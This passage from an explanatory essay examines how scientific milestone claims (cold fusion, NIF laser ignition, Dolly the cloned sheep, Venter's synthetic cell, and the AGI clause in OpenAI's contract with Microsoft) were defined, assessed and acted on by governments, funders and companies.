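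Supporters could answer that the failed cells had the wrong palladium, too little current or too little time. The panel acknowledged this version of the experimenter's regress and wrote that people could dismiss any good negative experiment as "merely not working for unknown reasons". It checked the proposed reasons against the positive results. Groups had reported excess heat with palladium from several suppliers, at both low and high currents, and sometimes after only a few hours. The panel found no difference in materials or methods that separated the successes from the failures. When groups with positive results sent their cells to other laboratories, the heat usually did not appear. During its visits, the panel never saw a cell that anyone claimed was producing excess heat at the time.

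In November, the panel concluded that the evidence for a new nuclear process was not persuasive. It also said that nobody could yet categorically prove or disprove every claim, and it could not explain a few reported bursts of heat. It recommended against special funding or research centres but supported modest, carefully designed experiments through existing programmes.

Cold fusion's supporters had some grounds to question the panel's independence. Its members included Mark Wrighton, who led the MIT experiments, and Steven Koonin, a Caltech theorist who had blamed the affair on the "incompetence and perhaps delusion" of Pons and Fleischmann at a meeting of the American Physical Society on 1 May. But the panel's strongest argument was the arithmetic about neutrons, which anyone could check.

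### Money before evidence

Politicians in Utah moved much faster than the laboratories.

| 1989 | Money | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | | Pons and Fleischmann hold their press conference |
| 7 April | Utah's legislature votes $5 million | |
| 26 April | The university asks Congress for $25 million | |
| 1 May | | Caltech presents its negative results |
| June | | Harwell gives up |
| July | | The federal panel's interim report advises against new efforts |
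| 7 August | The National Cold Fusion Institute opens in Salt Lake City | |
| November | | The panel's final report |

Utah was to release its $5 million only after scientists had confirmed the discovery, and a state council would decide whether they had. The state released the money that summer, although Caltech and Harwell had already reported failure and the federal panel had advised against new efforts. The condition offered little protection because the state, which hoped to profit from cold fusion, had appointed the council.

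Congress did not provide the $25 million, but attempts to repeat the experiment cost the Energy Department's laboratories roughly $1 million a month over a period of three or four months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. The panel estimated total spending on cold fusion experiments in the United States at several tens of millions of dollars. Much of this was the ordinary cost of checking a surprising claim, but other people might not have had to spend it if Pons and Fleischmann had first run proper controls.

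The panel's advice probably helped to keep federal money away from cold fusion, since the Energy Secretary had asked for the advice and no special programme followed. Congress might have refused to fund one anyway. Most physicists had already made up their minds by the time the panel reported, many of them at the meeting on 1 May.

### The stigma

Utah's institute closed in June 1991. An outside review of the university's experiments had found some evidence of excess heat but no proof that fusion caused it, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *REVIEW PANEL FINDS NO PROOF OF COLD FUSION*. Pons and Fleischmann moved to a Japanese-backed laboratory in France, which closed in 1998 after spending about £12 million on cold fusion.

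The Caltech physicist David Goodstein described in Engineering & Science (1994) how cold fusion had become a pariah field. Its researchers held their own conferences, and mainstream journals almost never published their papers, so their work got little of the criticism that might have improved it. Some of them risked good reputations by working in the field. Goodstein's friend Francesco Scaramuzzi, who headed a low-temperature physics group at a national laboratory near Rome, had been one of the laboratory's more distinguished scientists long before 1989.

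Many researchers stopped using the name "cold fusion" and now usually speak of low-energy nuclear reactions. In 2004 the Energy Department reviewed the evidence again and came to much the same conclusions as in 1989.

Google was more willing to take the risk. From 2015 it spent around $10 million on a project in which about 30 researchers looked for cold fusion with better instruments. They did not announce the project until they had results, which appeared in *Nature* in 2019. They found no evidence of cold fusion, but they did not claim to have ruled it out, because it was very difficult to get as much deuterium into the palladium as some supporters think necessary.

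ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk energy research, held a workshop on cold fusion in November 2021. *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (Greco, 2021) reviewed the department's two earlier assessments. In February 2023 the agency awarded $10 million to eight teams, with an emphasis on looking for nuclear products as well as heat. The 1989 panel had recommended such experiments, but the government took more than 33 years to fund a coordinated set.

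It's hard to say what was lost because of the stigma. The Google project suggests that the world did not miss a new source of energy, but palladium full of deuterium may have deserved more study than it got. In 2025 researchers at the University of British Columbia, led by a chemist from the Google project, bombarded palladium with deuterium ions. They reported in *Nature* that also loading the metal with deuterium electrochemically raised the rate of fusion by about 15%. The process used vastly more energy than it released. Although nobody disputes that bombardment can cause fusion, few young scientists in the 1990s would have risked their careers on such an experiment.

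### A definition fixed in 1997

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a laser the size of a sports stadium at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It fires 192 beams into a gold-lined metal can about a centimetre tall. The light heats the can, filling it with X-rays that burn off the outside of a diamond capsule about 2 millimetres wide. As the surface flies outward, the rest of the capsule collapses at almost 400 kilometres a second and squeezes the frozen fuel inside, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. If the centre gets hot and dense enough, fusion starts there. The helium nuclei it produces heat the fuel around them, and the fusion spreads for less than a billionth of a second before the capsule blows apart.

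Researchers called this ignition, but did not agree on exactly what the word meant. In 1997 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, had to judge whether the Energy Department was ready to build the laser. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997) acknowledged the lack of consensus and adopted its own definition, a gain above 1:

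Gain = fusion energy released / laser energy that reaches the target

In the NIF's design, the target includes the metal can as well as the capsule. The committee could have chosen an easier threshold. It expected fusion to double the temperature at the centre at a gain of about 0.1, and to start spreading into the colder fuel at a gain of about 0.3. Many physicists would have called the start of that spread ignition.

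The National Academies' review committee thought the NIF would probably reach ignition, and Livermore's calculations predicted a gain of about 6. But the review's *Executive Summary* listed maintaining nuclear weapons without test explosions as the laser's main purpose, and the full review said this type of laser was too inefficient for a power station. Anyone who read the full review in 1997 would have known that a gain above 1 did not mean useful electricity.

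Koonin chaired this committee too. Opponents of nuclear weapons research, led by the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued over its closed meetings and alleged that members had conflicts of interest. According to the Fusion Program Notes' *ICF Academy Panel Report* (1997), a judge temporarily barred the Energy Department from relying on the review. The department approved construction within days anyway, saying it did not need the report. The committee was therefore not perfectly neutral, but its definition was clear enough that the laser could fail to meet it.

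### Missing the target in 2012

The NIF started work in 2009, and its managers ran a campaign to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. When the campaign ended, they were still about a factor of ten short. Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (2012) quoted Donald Cook, the official in charge at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), as saying, "Ignition was never the endgame." His colleague Christopher Deeney admitted that if the computer models had been accurate, they would have been announcing ignition.

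Cook was right about the documents, since the 1997 review had put weapons first. But Livermore had spent years promoting the laser as a step towards clean power and was designing a power station based on it. *World's Most Powerful Laser Facility Shifts Focus to Warheads*, a November 2012 *Nature* story carried by *Scientific American*, quoted a senior scientist who said the laboratory had "oversold the energy aspect". A congressional aide said, "We're disappointed." Officials kept the definition of ignition but changed which of the laser's purposes they emphasised.

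By 2016 the Department of Energy was no longer sure that the National Ignition Facility's laser could achieve ignition. Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016) described a new goal, to determine by 2020 whether ignition was possible at all. Stephen Bodner, a former head of laser fusion at the Naval Research Laboratory, had predicted in 1995 that instabilities would stop the capsules from collapsing evenly. He said the government's latest report had vindicated him, which was reasonable at the time.

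In August 2021 one shot produced eight times as much energy as any before it. *Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, Acree and Adams, 2022) reported 1.37 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy from 1.92 MJ of laser light, a gain of 0.72. The shot counted as ignition under nine versions of another definition, which goes back to the British engineer John Lawson, because the fuel was heating itself faster than it lost heat. The paper's opening summary stated that the shot did not meet the 1997 definition.

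If the committee had not set a threshold, Livermore could have declared complete success in 2021 and made a respectable case from the physics. But faults in five similar shots cut the energy released by factors of roughly two to five, so a declaration might have led to a long argument about whether one good shot was enough.

### The shot of 5 December 2022

For the next design, the team used about 8% more laser energy and a capsule wall about 7% thicker. At 2.05 MJ of laser light, the shot on 5 December 2022 released 3.15 MJ, according to the figures in *Co4ICF* (2026), a paper on using machine learning to design laser pulses:

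3.15 / 2.05 = 1.54

The peer-reviewed paper *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, 2024) rounds the energy released to 3.1 MJ, with an uncertainty of 0.16 MJ. Even the bottom of that range gives a gain of about 1.4, well above the threshold of 1.

The Energy Department declared ignition on 13 December. The number depends on where one starts counting the energy, and the same shot has at least four gains:

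| What counts as the energy put in | Amount | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Work done in squeezing the fuel | 0.018 MJ | 173 |
| X-rays the capsule absorbed | 0.26 MJ | 12 |
| Laser light that reached the target | 2.05 MJ | 1.5 |
| Electricity from the grid | About 300 MJ | 0.01 |

All four are correct. The last is the one that matters to anyone hoping for electricity from fusion, and Livermore disclosed it. Kritcher (2023), the shot's lead designer, put the electricity used at more than 300 to 400 MJ in the slides *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*, and added that there was "still long way to go!" The shot released 3.15 MJ, less than one kilowatt-hour.

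This is the objection about the system boundary again. The strawberry robot's makers left out the two technicians because it suited them, but the committee drew the NIF's boundary at the laser light before the machine existed. It had a good reason, since it wanted to know whether the fusion would work, and the laser's efficiency is largely a separate engineering problem. Newspapers that reported "net energy" without saying what they had left out misled readers, and the government's talk of clean power added to the confusion.

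A power station would need a much higher gain. Suppose a better laser turned 10% of its electricity into light, and turbines turned 40% of the fusion heat back into electricity. The target would need a gain of 1 / (0.1 × 0.4) = 25 just to power the laser. The station would also have to fire many times a second (Livermore's plan called for almost 1,000 capsules a minute), while the NIF needs hours between shots.

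Later shots showed that the result was not a fluke, though not every one passed. Two repeats in 2023 had gains of 1.9 and 1. The record is from 7 April 2025, when the NIF released 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light, a gain of 4.13 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Divided by the 300 MJ of electricity used, that output is still a gain of only about 0.03. The record still stood in March 2026, when *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026) described a planned upgrade that would raise the laser's energy by 20% and might allow shots of 30 MJ or more. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reported that damage to the laser's optics had forced the facility to limit the laser's energy temporarily.

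### What ignition did for budgets and investors

The missed target in 2012 led officials to cut ignition experiments from about 80% of the laser's time to less than half. Its effect on the budget is less certain. The NNSA requested $84 million for the ignition campaign for 2013, down from $109 million a year. But it sent that request to Congress in early 2012, months before the deadline passed, so the final failure can't have caused the reduction.

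Success is also hard to link to public funding. Congress raised the budget for this kind of fusion research from about $580 million to about $630 million in the month of the 2022 announcement, but it had been negotiating the bill for most of the year. The Energy Department had already offered up to $50 million to private fusion companies in September. In April 2026 the NNSA (2026) approved the laser upgrade to help it assess and modernise nuclear weapons, the purpose the 1997 review had put first.

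Private investment in fusion did not jump after the ignition shot. By the Fusion Industry Association's count, companies raised about $2.8 billion in the year before its 2022 survey and about $1.4 billion in the following year, which included the announcement. Commonwealth Fusion Systems accounted for much of the earlier total, raising $1.8 billion in December 2021 for a machine that uses magnets instead of lasers. Higher interest rates may have hidden some effect of the ignition shot, but the investment boom began before it.

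The strongest sign that the shot had an effect is Pacific Fusion, a company founded afterwards that wants to compress fuel with large pulses of electric current. Its paper *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025) cites the NIF's result as evidence that inertial fusion can produce a gain. The company is aiming for the harder goal of a gain above 1 for the whole facility, a measure on which the paper puts the NIF at 0.016. It broke ground on a research campus in Albuquerque in August 2026, and the NNSA (2026) signed an agreement to work with it. Its founders might have raised the money without the NIF's result, but they would have found it harder to explain why the physics should work.

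In April 2023, soon after the shot, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose to regulate fusion machines under its rules for radioactive materials, which are lighter than those for nuclear reactors. It had been working on the question because of a law President Trump signed in January 2019, so the timing was probably a coincidence.

There is little evidence on how ignition affected researchers' careers. The NIF's earlier failure at least did not ruin them, although the facility had missed its goal by a factor of ten after far more had been spent on it than on cold fusion. Laser fusion used accepted physics, and its researchers could show their data and explain how far they had to go. They also had a sponsor who wanted the laser for another purpose. Pons and Fleischmann announced a success that other scientists could not reproduce and continued to defend it, which seems to be much worse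 for a scientist than missing a deadline.

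## The cloned sheep and the synthetic cell: claims that brought government reviews

Two announcements in biology led the US government to consider restrictions almost at once, whereas it is hard to find a claim about chess, quantum computers, proteins or fusion that led a government to restrict research. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland revealed that they had cloned an adult sheep, and nine days after the news broke President Clinton banned federal funding for cloning human beings. In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American research organisation, announced a bacterium controlled by a genome that its scientists had made from chemicals. President Obama asked for an ethics review the same day, but the review ended in advice rather than a ban.

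### A lamb from an udder cell

Almost every cell in an animal contains a full set of genes, but a skin or udder cell uses only some of them. Biologists did not know whether a cell from an adult mammal could produce a whole new animal. Ian Wilmut's team at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, tested this with the biotechnology firm PPL Therapeutics. They removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all the genes, from a Scottish Blackface sheep's egg. They then fused the egg with an udder cell from a six-year-old Finn Dorset ewe, which gave it the Finn Dorset's genes, and later put the embryo into a surrogate mother.

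The surrogate, another Blackface, gave birth to Dolly on 5 July 1996. The University of Edinburgh's *The Life of Dolly* describes the lamb's white face as an early clue that the cloning had worked, since the surrogate's was black. The method was very inefficient. Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing* reported that the team made 277 nuclear transfers to get one lamb.

### Nine days to a funding ban

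*The Observer*, a British newspaper, broke the story on 23 February 1997. The next day Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to review the ethics and law of cloning. On 4 March he banned federal funding for cloning people and asked privately funded researchers to observe a voluntary moratorium. When a reporter asked how much federal money was going to such work, he replied that as far as he knew there was none (Clinton, 1997, *Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings*).

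Federal rules already barred most federal funding for human cloning. Since 1996 Congress had prohibited the health department from paying for research that creates or destroys human embryos. But the restrictions did not explicitly cover embryos intended for a pregnancy or bind every federal agency, as Lisa Seachrist reported for BioWorld, a biotechnology news service. Clinton extended the funding ban to cover both.

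Since the ban stopped no known project, its main use was probably to calm people down. Harold Varmus, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), more or less admitted this in the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research*, saying that Clinton "was trying to provide some reassurance to the public". Time's *To Ban or Not to Ban?* suggested that Clinton also wanted to act before a conservative Congress did.

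In June the National Bioethics Advisory Commission concluded that it was morally unacceptable for anyone, with public or private money, to try to create a child this way. It recommended a federal ban that would expire after three to five years, so that Congress would have to reconsider the question. It wanted no new restrictions on cloning animals, cells or DNA. Clinton sent Congress a bill along these lines on 9 June.

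Pat Mooney of the campaign group RAFI, now the ETC Group, complained that the commission had reduced a broad moral debate to a question of safety. His complaint was partly fair. The commission discussed the possible harm to a cloned child's sense of identity and to family life, but its members reached consensus because the technique was unsafe. They left the other questions open for a national debate.

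Neither the ban nor the bill restricted what Wilmut's team had done. Both addressed the next step people feared, much as recent US laws on frontier AI address catastrophic harm rather than whether a system counts as AGI.

### The evidence came later

By January 1998 nobody had repeated the experiment. That month *Dolly Confirmation*, a letter to *Science* by two biologists (Sgaramella and Zinder, 1998), objected that one success in some 400 tries was "an anecdote, not a result". Their number is higher than 277 because it includes failed fusion attempts. The letter also pointed out that the Finn Dorset ewe had been pregnant when the team took her cells. If the cell that became Dolly had come from the fetus, she was not the clone of an adult, and the same group had already cloned sheep from fetal cells. Four genetic markers in Dolly matched those in the udder cells, but sheep are so inbred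 that this was weaker evidence than it sounded.

Wilmut and his colleagues Keith Campbell and Alan Colman replied that the laboratory had been growing no other Finn Dorset cells at the time, and that a stray fetal cell could not have taken over the culture so quickly. However, they had kept no tissue from the fetus, so they could not test that possibility. They said it was too early to expect other groups to have repeated the work, since only 11 months had passed and a sheep's pregnancy lasts five. They also conceded that they could have prevented the doubts by leaving a sample of the original tissue with a neutral third party. Kasparov had sought a similar safeguard when he asked IBM to seal Deep Blue's logs.

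In February 1998, while these doubts were unresolved, bills to ban research on human cloning reached the Senate floor, The Spokesman-Review reported. Confirmation came in July, when *Nature* published DNA tests that matched Dolly to the donor ewe, along with a report from a team in Hawaii that had cloned adult mice. Wilmut had faced growing scepticism until then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Experiment’s Success Confirms Cloning Works*. He wrote in Scientific American's *Cloning for Medicine* (1998) that Dolly was beyond doubt the clone of an adult, though he could not be certain which type of udder cell she came from.

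Clinton had therefore acted more than 16 months before the claim was secure. Utah's legislature acted about as quickly on cold fusion in 1989 and wasted millions of dollars. Clinton's ban risked much less. If Sgaramella and Zinder had been right, the ban would have blocked federal funding for something that nobody was doing and that might not have been possible, and the president could have withdrawn the order. A ban on research already under way would have needed better evidence.

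### Why Congress never passed a ban

On 7 January 1998 Richard Seed, a Chicago scientist, announced that he intended to clone a human being. Members of Congress responded with bills to ban or suspend human cloning. Medical organisations, the biotechnology industry and many scientists opposed the bills, and none became law.

The dispute was about cloning embryos for research, as hardly anyone defended cloning babies. Scientists hoped to take stem cells, which can develop into other kinds of cell, from a cloned embryo about a week old and use them to grow tissue that a patient's immune system would accept. Supporters of a complete ban argued that a partial ban would be impossible to enforce and that it was wrong to create embryos in order to destroy them. Opponents argued that a complete ban would block treatments for serious diseases. In 2002 a new presidential council voted unanimously against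 cloning children, but only 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium on cloning for research.

The House of Representatives passed complete bans on human cloning in two successive Congresses, but neither passed the Senate. The Center for Public Integrity counted about 44 cloning bills in the years after Dolly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006), 15 states had cloning laws by April 2006. Thirteen prohibited cloning to produce a child, and at least six of those also prohibited cloning for research. The Food and Drug Administration told researchers in 2001 that they would need its permission to clone a person, although some legal scholars doubted it had the authority to require this.

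Britain's Parliament banned reproductive cloning in November 2001 but left research cloning legal under licence. The United Nations had the same argument as Congress. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, but after more than three years of negotiation the General Assembly adopted only a declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions (Arsanjani, 2017, *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*). The Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reported that Britain would vote against the declaration because it called on states to ban all forms of cloning.

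### Clonaid and Hwang

On 27 December 2002 the company Clonaid announced the birth of the first human clone, a girl nicknamed Eve. The leader of the Raelians, a sect that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, had founded the company. *Human Cloning* (Johnson, 2003) describes how Clonaid promised genetic tests and then said the parents feared losing custody of the child. Clonaid never produced any proof.

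The NIH's legislative summary *Cloning* states that the announcement led several members of Congress to introduce bills soon after the new session opened. The House passed one by 241 votes to 155 on 27 February 2003, two months after the supposed birth. But Johnson notes that it was essentially the same bill the House had passed in the previous Congress, so Clonaid probably affected the timing of the vote but not the bill's content. The Senate still took no action.

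Clonaid may have had more influence in South Korea. *Review of the Oscillation of Research Regulations for Bioethics* (Hyeon, An and colleagues, 2023) reports that the health ministry published a bioethics bill in 2002 after Clonaid's Korean branch said it was working on human cloning. Legislators submitted their own bills after the announcement about Eve, and the National Assembly passed a Bioethics Act in December 2003. Here too the claim was not the only influence, since the ministry had been working on a draft since 2000. A more recent paper, *What counts as an embryo?*, traces the law to the public debate over Dolly.

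Hwang Woo Suk's claims, unlike Clonaid's, convinced many scientists. In February 2004 his team at Seoul National University reported that it had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. In May 2005 it reported eleven more sets of stem cells, each matched to a patient. That November his American co-author, Gerald Schatten, accused him of misconduct in obtaining eggs, some of which had come from junior members of Hwang's laboratory. Korean journalists and scientists then found problems with the data. The university investigated and by 10 January 2006 had found that both results were fabricated. Hwang had said he used 185 eggs, but according to *Patterns of globalized reproduction* his laboratory's records showed at least 273.

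Two American groups, at the company Advanced Cell Technology and the University of California in San Francisco, stopped trying to clone human embryos after Hwang's first announcement and said in May 2006 that they would resume. The Congressional Research Service reports that they paused because the company had run out of money and the university's experiments had not worked. The timing alone therefore does not show that Hwang's false success drove his competitors out of the field.

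Hwang's effect on American law is also doubtful. *Differential Impact of Science Policy* reports that his claim caused a stir among US scientists about their government's restrictions on stem cell research. On 24 May 2005, within a week of his second paper, the House voted to allow federal funding for research on more embryonic stem cells. But that bill was about embryos left over from fertility treatment, not cloned ones. The Senate passed it in July 2006, six months after the fraud came out, and President Bush vetoed it. If support for the bill had depended on Hwang's claim, it should have fallen when the claim collapsed.

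The damage was greater in South Korea. In 2008 the National Assembly amended the Bioethics Act to limit which eggs researchers could use and to protect the women who donated them, but it kept the existing limited permission for cloning research. Hyeon and colleagues argue that the country's embryonic stem cell research lost its vitality after the affair. They also mention that in 2006 and 2007 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka showed how to make similar stem cells from ordinary adult cells, without eggs or embryos. This may have contributed to the decline, because it gave researchers everywhere a reason to change methods.

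Korean research funders later described the affair as a trauma. *Stepping Into and Out of the Void* reports that one funder said the public's doubts had spread to other basic research, so when scientists announce a world first, people ask whether it is true or another Hwang scandal.

### What Venter's team made

The Venter Institute announced its synthetic cell on 20 May 2010. Its scientists had started with the known genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats, and made a few changes, including "watermarks" that identified the DNA as theirs. They ordered the DNA in short, chemically made pieces and joined them, partly inside yeast cells, into a loop of about 1.08 million letters. Then they transplanted the loop into a living cell of a related species. The cell began to follow the new instructions and divide, and its descendants were *M. mycoides*.

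People argued about what to call the result, though nobody seriously disputed the result itself. The team's paper in *Science* was carefully titled "Creation of a Bacterial Cell Controlled by a Chemically Synthesized Genome". But Venter told reporters that the cell was the first self-replicating species on Earth to have a computer for a parent, and newspapers asked whether he had created life.

The team's argument for calling it a "synthetic cell" was that the original cell's natural proteins are diluted away as it divides. Each division roughly halves the share of them that any descendant inherits, so after 30 divisions the share is 1/2^30, or about one part in a billion. A bacterium has far fewer than a billion protein molecules, so a typical descendant contains none of the originals, only proteins that the synthetic genome specified.

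That doesn't amount to creating life, however, because, as the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues pointed out in *New Directions* (2010), the team had put its genome into a cell that was already alive, and the genome was a variant of a natural one. Without that cell, the DNA would have done nothing. The commission thought making a living thing entirely from chemicals was still a remote prospect. As with the strawberry robot, the dispute was over the system boundary.

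### "Prudent vigilance"

Obama made the request so quickly that the White House had probably heard about the paper beforehand. He gave the commission six months to weigh the benefits and risks of synthetic biology, the attempt to engineer organisms with new functions. The commission held three public meetings and published its report on 16 December 2010.

The commission found no reason for additional federal regulations or a moratorium. It instead recommended "prudent vigilance", by which it meant assessing benefits and risks before and after projects begin, and limiting a technology's use when necessary. In most of its 18 recommendations, it asked the government to coordinate or review existing government work. The commission also wanted a risk assessment before anyone released synthetic organisms into the environment, and ethics training for engineers new to biology. If later reviews revealed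 serious unmanaged risks, the commission said, the government should "consider" making oversight compulsory for all researchers. That is much weaker than a trigger, since the government could consider compulsory oversight and then do nothing.

The commission thought phrases such as "creating life" and "playing God" got in the way of public understanding. It proposed that a private organisation check the facts behind announcements in the field, which would have created a standing body to assess milestone claims.

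The commission's press release was titled *Presidential Commission on Bioethics Calls for Enhanced Federal Oversight*, but critics thought the report recommended very little oversight. Darnovsky's *Bioethics Commission on Synthetic Biology* (2010) reported that 58 public interest organisations from 22 countries had signed a letter calling the recommendations "deeply flawed". GMWatch's *U.S. Presidential Commission's recommendations on synthetic biology* (2010) noted with some irritation that the biotechnology industry's trade association had welcomed them.

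According to BioEdge's *Synthetic biology report under fire*, the groups objected that the commission had ignored the precautionary principle, the idea that people should show a risky activity is safe before it goes ahead. They also said it had not properly examined environmental risks and had put too much faith in "suicide genes", which are supposed to kill an organism that escapes. The last objection is a good one, because a mutation can disable such a gene, and the bacteria with that mutation will be the ones that survive. But the commission had only suggested suicide genes as one option, and it asked for a continuing review of whether synthetic organisms could multiply outside the laboratory.

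The commission rejected a more extreme form of precaution than its critics had proposed. It argued against blocking all progress until every risk is known and neutralised, but the 58 groups wanted strong federal oversight, and a government can impose binding rules without stopping a field. Hoffman (2010), in *The President’s Bioethics Commission Misses the Mark on Synthetic Biology*, had already called prudent vigilance "a poor substitute for precaution" when the draft recommendations came out. The commission's better argument was that synthetic biology was too new for precise rules, and that existing rules seemed to be managing its risks.

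### Why one claim brought a ban and the other advice

The most likely reason is that Dolly gave lawmakers one specific act to ban. A law can ban creating a child by nuclear transfer without restricting anyone else. People worried that synthetic organisms might escape, damage ecosystems or serve as weapons, but no single act would lead to all of these, and the same techniques might produce vaccines and fuels. The history of the cloning bills supports this explanation, because broad agreement on banning cloned babies broke down as soon as a ban also covered research that might help patients.

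The commission in 2010 also favored restraint because many moral objections concerned things synthetic biology could not yet do. This can't explain the difference from 1997, because nobody could clone a person then either.

Public revulsion clearly mattered. The 1997 commission described much of the initial reaction to human cloning as negative, while the 2010 commission heard relatively few objections from religious or secular ethicists to synthetic biology as it then stood. But this explanation is hard to separate from the first, since people were disgusted by the very act they wanted to ban. Revulsion was also not enough for Congress to pass a federal law.

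Existing law explains the speed of Clinton's response better than its content. The government already restricted spending on embryo research, so he could extend the restriction by memorandum without waiting for Congress. In 2010 the NIH already had safety guidelines for genetic engineering, so the commission could argue that new rules were unnecessary. In both cases, existing rules left a gap for privately funded research. The 1997 commission wanted a law to close it, while the 2010 commission was content to keep it under review.

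The original claimants behaved much alike. Wilmut publicly opposed cloning people, and Venter's group had asked bioethicists to examine its plans more than ten years before the announcement. But in cloning, Seed and Clonaid soon said that they would clone people, as the public feared, or already had. Their claims alone were enough to prompt new bills in Congress. Synthetic biology had amateur enthusiasts, whom the commission considered and decided not to restrict, but nobody comparable who said they would do what people feared.

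## The AGI clause in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

Politicians could choose how to respond to Dolly and the synthetic cell, but OpenAI's contract with Microsoft left less room for choice. Under terms dating from 2019, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had built AGI, and Microsoft would then have no right to the new technology. The companies later added a profit threshold and then a panel of experts. On 27 April 2026 they replaced the trigger, which OpenAI had never used, with fixed dates.

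### The terms of 2019

In the Charter it published in April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It was then a nonprofit, with the stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. (The Charter also promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and will help it, but that promise was separate from the Microsoft deal.)

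Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI needed the money for computing power and planned to cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) identifies that phrase as the first public sign of the arrangement. The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract uses the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI almost word for word.

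Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, except for certain property related to AGI, which OpenAI kept, according to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), published by Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, which investigated the partnership. Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023) quoted OpenAI's explanation that the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had attained AGI, and that the licences and other commercial terms "only apply to pre-AGI technology". These terms were meant to stop a single profit-driven company from controlling a technology that might change the world.

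The Charter's definition is adequate as a mission statement but is a poor test, partly because it doesn't say how to measure "most" work. Suppose 60 people in a town do manual work for a total of $3 million a year, and 40 do office work for $5 million. A system that outperformed only the office workers would outperform people at most of the work if measured by pay, but not if measured by number of workers. A court would have had to choose between the two measures.

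The board was not an independent adjudicator either. In early November 2023, three of its six members were senior OpenAI executives. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned four days later with a new board. Microsoft had no seat on the board and no right to appoint members, but it helped choose a board that could end its rights under the contract. Court documents obtained by GeekWire show that Altman discussed candidates with Microsoft's leaders by text message during those days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, turned one down, and its chief technology officer replied "Strong strong no" to another.

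Accounts differ on what Microsoft thought of the clause when it signed. The Information reported that its executives had few reservations in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that some executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" but that Microsoft was too far behind in AI to refuse. Microsoft's chief technology officer had written in June 2019 that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead. Both accounts may be true, since a company can accept a bad clause that it never expects to matter.

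### Who would gain from a declaration

An example with invented figures shows what the clause was worth to each side. Suppose OpenAI expects a new system to bring in $40 billion a year, and the contract has four years left. At the reported rate of 20% of revenue, Microsoft would collect $8 billion a year, or $32 billion in all. If OpenAI declares the system to be AGI and the declaration stands, Microsoft gets none of this.

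Microsoft would probably sue. Say that the lawsuit and the damage to the partnership would cost OpenAI $6 billion, and that OpenAI's lawyers give it a one in four chance of winning. The average gain from declaring is then:

(0.25 × $32 billion) − $6 billion = $2 billion

OpenAI would gain on average from declaring AGI even if it expected a court to reject the declaration. The system's actual capabilities affect this calculation only by changing OpenAI's chance of winning.

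If OpenAI was going to declare AGI, it had a reason to do so early, because each year of waiting would reduce the possible saving by $8 billion. But it relied on Microsoft for computing power. If a quarrel would cost $10 billion rather than $6 billion, OpenAI would do better to wait until it had a stronger case or other suppliers. Microsoft would always prefer a later declaration, and one made after the contract expired would cost it nothing.

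OpenAI could also benefit from the clause without using it. In the first version of the example, a declaration would cost Microsoft $8 billion on average, not counting its legal fees and the loss of the technology for its products. Microsoft should therefore be willing to pay up to $8 billion to remove the clause, and OpenAI should accept anything above $2 billion. They could make a deal at any price between those figures without settling what AGI means.

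By 2025 each chief executive was describing AGI in a way that suited his company. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* reported that Altman had suggested AGI was near. Nadella said the test would be whether the world economy grew by 10% a year, which would put AGI well after the end of the contract. Both may have been sincere, but nobody could tell from their statements alone.

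### The $100 billion threshold

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and the companies added a financial test for AGI. Outsiders learned of it in December 2024 from a report in The Information, which Willison quotes. Under the test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

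Some coverage, such as heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, left out the word "ability" and described a model that actually generates $100 billion in profit. A test of actual profits would have made the clause almost useless, because OpenAI was losing about $5 billion a year and, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, did not expect an annual profit until 2029. It could hardly have earned $100 billion before the contract ended in 2030, but it could claim the ability to do so much sooner.

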